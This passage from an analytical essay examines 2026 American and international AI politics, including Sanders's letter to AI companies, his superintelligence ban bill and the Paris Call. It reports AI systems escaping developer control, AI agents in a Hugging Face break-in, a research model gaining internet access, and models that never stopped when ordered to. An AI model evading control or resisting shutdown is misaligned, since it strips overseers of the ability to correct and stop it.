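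The Hugging Face break-in doesn't explain why Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue either, because they agreed in May and the break-in happened in July. It may have made the incident channel more urgent, and it probably made the channel easier to defend at home, since an AI incident was no longer hypothetical. But Trump's advisers had wanted a channel of this kind since the spring.

Asia Times (2026) summarises another explanation from Chinese state media and commentators. They said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage in AI, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The dates count against this too, because the two leaders had agreed to the dialogue two months before the conference.

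The talks support only a weak form of Krueger's claim that the two governments can discuss AI. Neither government has reported that any American official asked a Chinese official in May, September or November to stop building superintelligence, so Krueger's complaint that nobody had tried was still fair at the end of the year.

### The August letter

In Congress, Sanders turned from the two presidents to the companies. On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asking them to pause AI development. By then, all three companies had reported that their models had escaped their control. The letter was not addressed to Google or xAI and did not mention China.

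Sanders mainly argued that the companies had already promised to stop if the risks became too great, and he wrote, "That moment is here." He quoted OpenAI's 2025 promise that, if its AI became dangerous enough to count as "critical", it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. Meta had said it would stop if it could not reduce a critical risk, and Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outpaced its safety procedures.

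The argument is clever because it only requires the companies to keep their word. But under each promise, the company itself judges whether it has reached the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Sanders's declaration that AI had become critical didn't bind anyone. Anthropic's promise was also out of date, since in February 2026 the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web later reported.

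On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite rating it "Critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said its own results supported the rating. OpenAI's promise allows such a release if the company believes its safeguards are strong enough, so a promise of this kind guarantees little to outsiders.

Sanders also cited the scientists at these companies who had called for a "pause button", though they had not yet asked for a pause.

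OpenAI paused some of its work twice. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI would pause some of its trial-and-error training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Neither was what Sanders had asked for, since both were short and the second was a response to a particular failure. In early September his office said that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to keep their promises, so he evidently didn't count the first pause.

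### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders had ended his letter by warning that he and his colleagues would act if the companies did not. On 3 September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, sets out the bill's main parts.

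The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would dissolve them.

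The bill would require monitoring of AI systems at every stage, including in the companies' laboratories. That improves on Tegmark's sandwich-shop standards, which would apply only when a product goes on sale. Casar also compared AI regulation with that of a food business, saying that the most advanced AI was less regulated than "the average food truck".

The definition of superintelligence is the weakest part of the proposed ban. In May, Sanders defined it as a system that is both smarter than any human and able to escape human control. The ban announced in September would instead cover any system that surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or has dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands".

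The last category could include products already on sale. In tests that Zeng's institute published, GPT-5.2 and two other models never stopped when ordered to. A court might decide that failing to stop is different from subverting a command, but developers would want to know that in advance, since they could face 20 years in prison. "Surpass human intelligence" is also vague, because chess programs have played better than any human since the 1990s. A clear law would have to specify which tasks count and how much better than people a system must be.

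This became the main criticism of the bill. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill also bans systems with listed "precursor" traits. Sanders could reply that some of today's AI is already too dangerous, as he told the companies in August. But then the bill's supporters should defend it as a ban on some existing systems rather than a ban on superintelligence. The 69 per cent of voters who agreed in February with prohibiting superintelligence were asked about a different policy.

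A pause that depends on a new department and its rules would probably last well over a year, because new agencies take time to build. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, for instance, and it opened a year later, before writing most of its rules. Chinese companies, on average about seven months behind, could catch up during the pause unless China paused too or American export controls slowed them down.

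The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies, and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. This goes further than the data center moratorium bill did. But like the moratorium, the American ban and pause would start before any other country had agreed to act, and a president could satisfy much of the clause by restricting chip exports without negotiating with Beijing.

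Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban and said it was unclear how much support the bill would get. He and Casar introduced it later in September, and it had not become law by early December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, they will have to reintroduce it.

The moratorium's chances look poor even after the Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections. Democratic senators such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman had already rejected it, and Trump could veto anything that passed. Casar seems to have adjusted his aims, as Reason reported in November that his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

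That would directly target the feedback loop behind Krueger's five-year forecast without affecting most existing products. But it would be hard to define, because Congress would have to decide when an engineer's use of an AI assistant counts as an AI improving itself.

### A private briefing and a joint stage

On 16 September, Sanders planned to put the case to his fellow senators in private. Curi (2026) reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that the hour-long briefing would feature Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. No one from China was due to speak, and The Next Web noted that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was either.

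Cotra was a good choice because she could tell senators about an attack on a real company, which is stronger evidence than the April panel had. It is unclear whether senators were listening. The briefing was private and open to both parties. Curi names no senator who had agreed to attend, and there is no public list of those who did. Even attendance would be weak evidence of support, since a senator might go out of curiosity or to argue.

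The day before, Sanders had spoken at the "Pro-Human Assembly", a Washington conference organised by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Steve Bannon spoke after him, which gave some substance to Tegmark's phrase "Bernie-to-Bannon coalition". CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026) reported that the issue was gaining momentum in both parties, although Trump wanted to speed up AI.

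But Sanders and Bannon disagreed about how to deal with China. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" AI from the Chinese Communist Party by denying China chips and American technology before Congress turned to regulating AI at home.

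Sanders and Bannon could still support the same bill. A law that restricts American companies and tightens export controls would give each of them something, and the international clause in Sanders's bill is loose enough to allow it. But they could not agree on foreign policy, because Bannon was not proposing to negotiate, although a government can still negotiate with a rival it has just cut off from its technology, as Bessent did in Shenzhen. Sanders had gained Casar's support for international cooperation, the subject of the April panel, but little other visible support in Congress.

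Sanders said in a Senate speech in early December that he would rather be safe than sorry. According to Giella, he also called AI a "national emergency" in the speech and again asked for a pause and a ban.

### The panel or the break-in

Alarm in Washington was clearly greater in September than in April, but the July incidents explain the change better than the panel does. Sanders's August letter and September announcement both base their case on AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, and neither mentions the panel. When he invited his colleagues to the briefing, he cited a viral post by Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI, his former employer, was taking the dangers seriously.

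The timing also suggests that the panel did not win over many people in Congress. Ten weeks passed between the panel and the start of the break-in, and some sign of support should have appeared in that time. But the best-documented reactions were hostile, including the Republican requests to look into foreign influence.

The panel probably had more effect on what Sanders asked for. Neither his moratorium bill in March nor the op-ed he wrote to promote it called for a treaty. Twelve days after the panel, he issued a statement calling for one and cited the scientists' warnings as his reason. He repeated the statement's description of superintelligence almost word for word on X on 3 September.

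Even this influence is uncertain, because Tegmark's institute had been campaigning for a prohibition since October 2025 and Sanders could have picked up the idea without holding a panel. Most likely, Tegmark and his allies supplied the policy and OpenAI's agents brought it an audience.

### Paris, New York and Manchester

Other governments made their own proposals in November, after four months of news about escaped AI agents. It would be hard to trace any of these proposals to the April panel.

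France's president, Emmanuel Macron, had the most tangible result. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed his Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) names France and Canada among the countries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", which lets a company decide which tests to allow. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

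The promise to share alerts could still be useful because it directly involves companies, which are usually the first to know when something has gone wrong. The channel between Washington and Beijing connects two governments that may find out late. Neither arrangement would have covered an incident at a Chinese laboratory unless Beijing chose to report it.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing the risks of AI within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His call is not binding, and he cannot make governments negotiate. Trump had rejected global regulation four days earlier.

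On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, a process that also worries Krueger and Casar.

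Britain's plan has an advantage over the Paris Call because the United States and China, as G20 members, will both take part in the talks. Their membership is also the plan's main difficulty, because the G20 works by consensus and Trump could block the compact or insist on weaker wording. The group's declarations are also not legally binding. Burnham does not yet have a binding AI law at home either. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported that he wanted international principles to come first.
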